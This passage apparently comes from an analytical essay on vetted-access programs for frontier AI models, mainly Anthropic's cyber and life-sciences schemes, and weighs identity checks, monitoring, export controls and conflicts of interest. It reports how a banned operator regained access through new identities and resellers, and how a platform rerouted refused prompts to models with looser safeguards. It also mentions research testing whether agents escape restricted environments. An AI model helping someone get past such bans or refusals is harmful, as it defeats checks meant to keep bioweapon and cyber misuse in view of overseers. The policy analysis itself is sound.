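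Foreign researchers have had a harder time getting access. Before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. In September, after the export controls, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organizations and said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. A hospital in Nairobi needs to find the flaws in its software as much as one in Chicago does, and attackers operate across borders. Governments understandably want to keep strong hacking tools from rivals, but a rule based on nationality also excludes allies and neutral countries.

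Wybitul acknowledges that a certificate-based scheme would exclude scientists in countries that don't issue certificates, and proposes approving these scientists manually until local authorities can provide an alternative. This is sensible but slow, and it gives the developer's staff a lot of discretion over applicants they know little about.

### False identities and genuine scientists

Vetting also has to catch people who lie about who they are. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind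 them. The operator later regained access with new identities and kept using resellers to reach AI models.

That case concerned ordinary access, so it isn't evidence that anyone has fooled a verification program. It does show that an email address and a plausible description of one's work are not enough. Verified accounts can also be stolen, which gives the thief their permissions without passing any check. Such accounts become more attractive to thieves as a scheme unlocks more. Monitoring can help if the thief's requests differ from the owner's usual ones, but a thief who also works in biology might not stand out.

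Better identity checks don't help when the worrying applicant is who they claim to be. According to Scripps News, the people in Anthropic's biological case studies were working scientists. One grant application came from a state-associated laboratory with access to high-containment facilities, and proposed studying how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. This laboratory might well have passed a check for a biosafety certificate, which shows that a laboratory can handle a virus safely but not what its government wants the results for.

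In another case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic thinks the weaker ones provided only limited uplift. The researcher also lost an account. Anthropic doesn't know whether the project was dangerous or was meant to identify natural strains that could start a pandemic, which it accepts as a legitimate use of such research. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards prevented harm or held back useful science.

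The operator in the chikungunya case used a platform that automatically rerouted prompts to models with looser safeguards when Claude refused them. Honest researchers can also switch models, though they lose some time and quality. If dishonest ones can switch just as easily, vetting by a single company does more to prevent misuse of that company's model than to protect the public.

### What the developer sees

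An AI company has to examine what vetted users do in order to catch any who turn to misuse. Many organizations have good reasons to object to this. A drug company's questions can reveal which molecule it plans to patent, and a bank's can reveal security flaws it hasn't fixed yet. Wybitul warns that linking real names to sensitive requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends monitoring tools that preserve privacy.

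Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that still monitors use automatically but keeps prompts and answers in storage the customer controls. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic said in September that it would release the system to enterprise customers in stages from the fall. Until it is ready, eligible members of the cyber program whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping any of their data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms.

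This arrangement suits a bank, which wants to catch a rogue employee as much as Anthropic does. It works less well if the organization itself is the problem. A laboratory secretly working on a weapon won't report its own staff, so someone else has to see the warning. The system is also designed for enterprises, and an independent researcher without her own cloud storage will probably have to accept the 30 days.

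### The company as judge

Anthropic writes the rules, decides who qualifies and can suspend someone on suspicion. It is also entering one of the fields it restricts. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that it has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans to run drug programs. It has bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A company applying for Mythos access might therefore have to describe its research to a future competitor.

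Anthropic's staff have also had the tool while others waited. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results Anthropic obtained with Mythos and Opus. In it, the company acknowledged that life science research was "currently blocked in our most capable model" and said that opening an access program for scientists was one of its highest priorities. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September.

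There are innocent explanations for this. A developer has to test a model's biology skills to know how dangerous they are, and its own scientists are easier to supervise than outsiders. Anthropic says it wants to do early-stage work in areas that traditional drug companies find financially unattractive, which would reduce the overlap with applicants. A spokesperson also said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Still, an applicant Anthropic turns down can't tell whether safety was the only reason.

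Anthropic runs the life sciences program in partnership with the US government, which makes it harder for the company to favor its own commercial interests but doesn't make decisions about access neutral. The same government had shut down Fable and Mythos over a minor finding, and a foreign laboratory may trust it even less than it trusts Anthropic. Wybitul's reliance on existing certificates has an advantage here, because biosafety authorities in many countries would decide who was qualified and the developer would only check the paperwork.

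### No scheme for machine-learning research

Neither company's published programs cover machine-learning research. Anthropic's two verification programs are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI's are for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Security lets customers outside those programs use Mythos 5.2, but only to find and repair flaws in code. A gene-therapy company that trains its own large model could be accepted into Anthropic's life sciences program and still trigger the filter on frontier LLM development, because all the other safeguards still apply to members of that program.

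The restrictions probably affect few people, but some of them do work that bears directly on safety. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the few users who spread and deepen understanding of AI outside the leading laboratories are crucial to keeping the technology safe. A safety researcher may need to train models with deliberate faults to study how the faults arise, which can resemble frontier development, or to test whether an agent will hack its way out of a restricted environment, which can resemble an attack. Anthropic expects the filter to have a small overall effect, but the overall effect could be small even if the filter stopped safety researchers every day.

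The recent reductions don't help answer this. Help Net Security's figures for Fable 5.2 include the changes in cyber blocks, biology blocks and total blocks, but not machine learning blocks. If all the blocks were in cyber or biology, the figures would fit a mix of about three cyber blocks to one biology block. They are too rounded to show whether there was a small third category or whether it grew.

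An ordinary identity check wouldn't be enough for a vetted-access scheme in machine learning, because Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up even honest rivals. Reviewers would also need to know how much computing power the applicant has, what the project is for and who will get the results. Many academics could easily satisfy them on the first point, since a university group with a few dozen chips can't train a frontier model. The group's published methods might help someone who can, but so might methods developed without Claude.

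Such a scheme would be imperfect, and a small laboratory might hesitate to describe unpublished work to the company whose models it studies. But Wybitul's point about refusals applies here. Anthropic already turns these researchers away, so admitting some of them would leave the others no worse off, and it would have little reason to refuse a group that could prove it was too small to compete.
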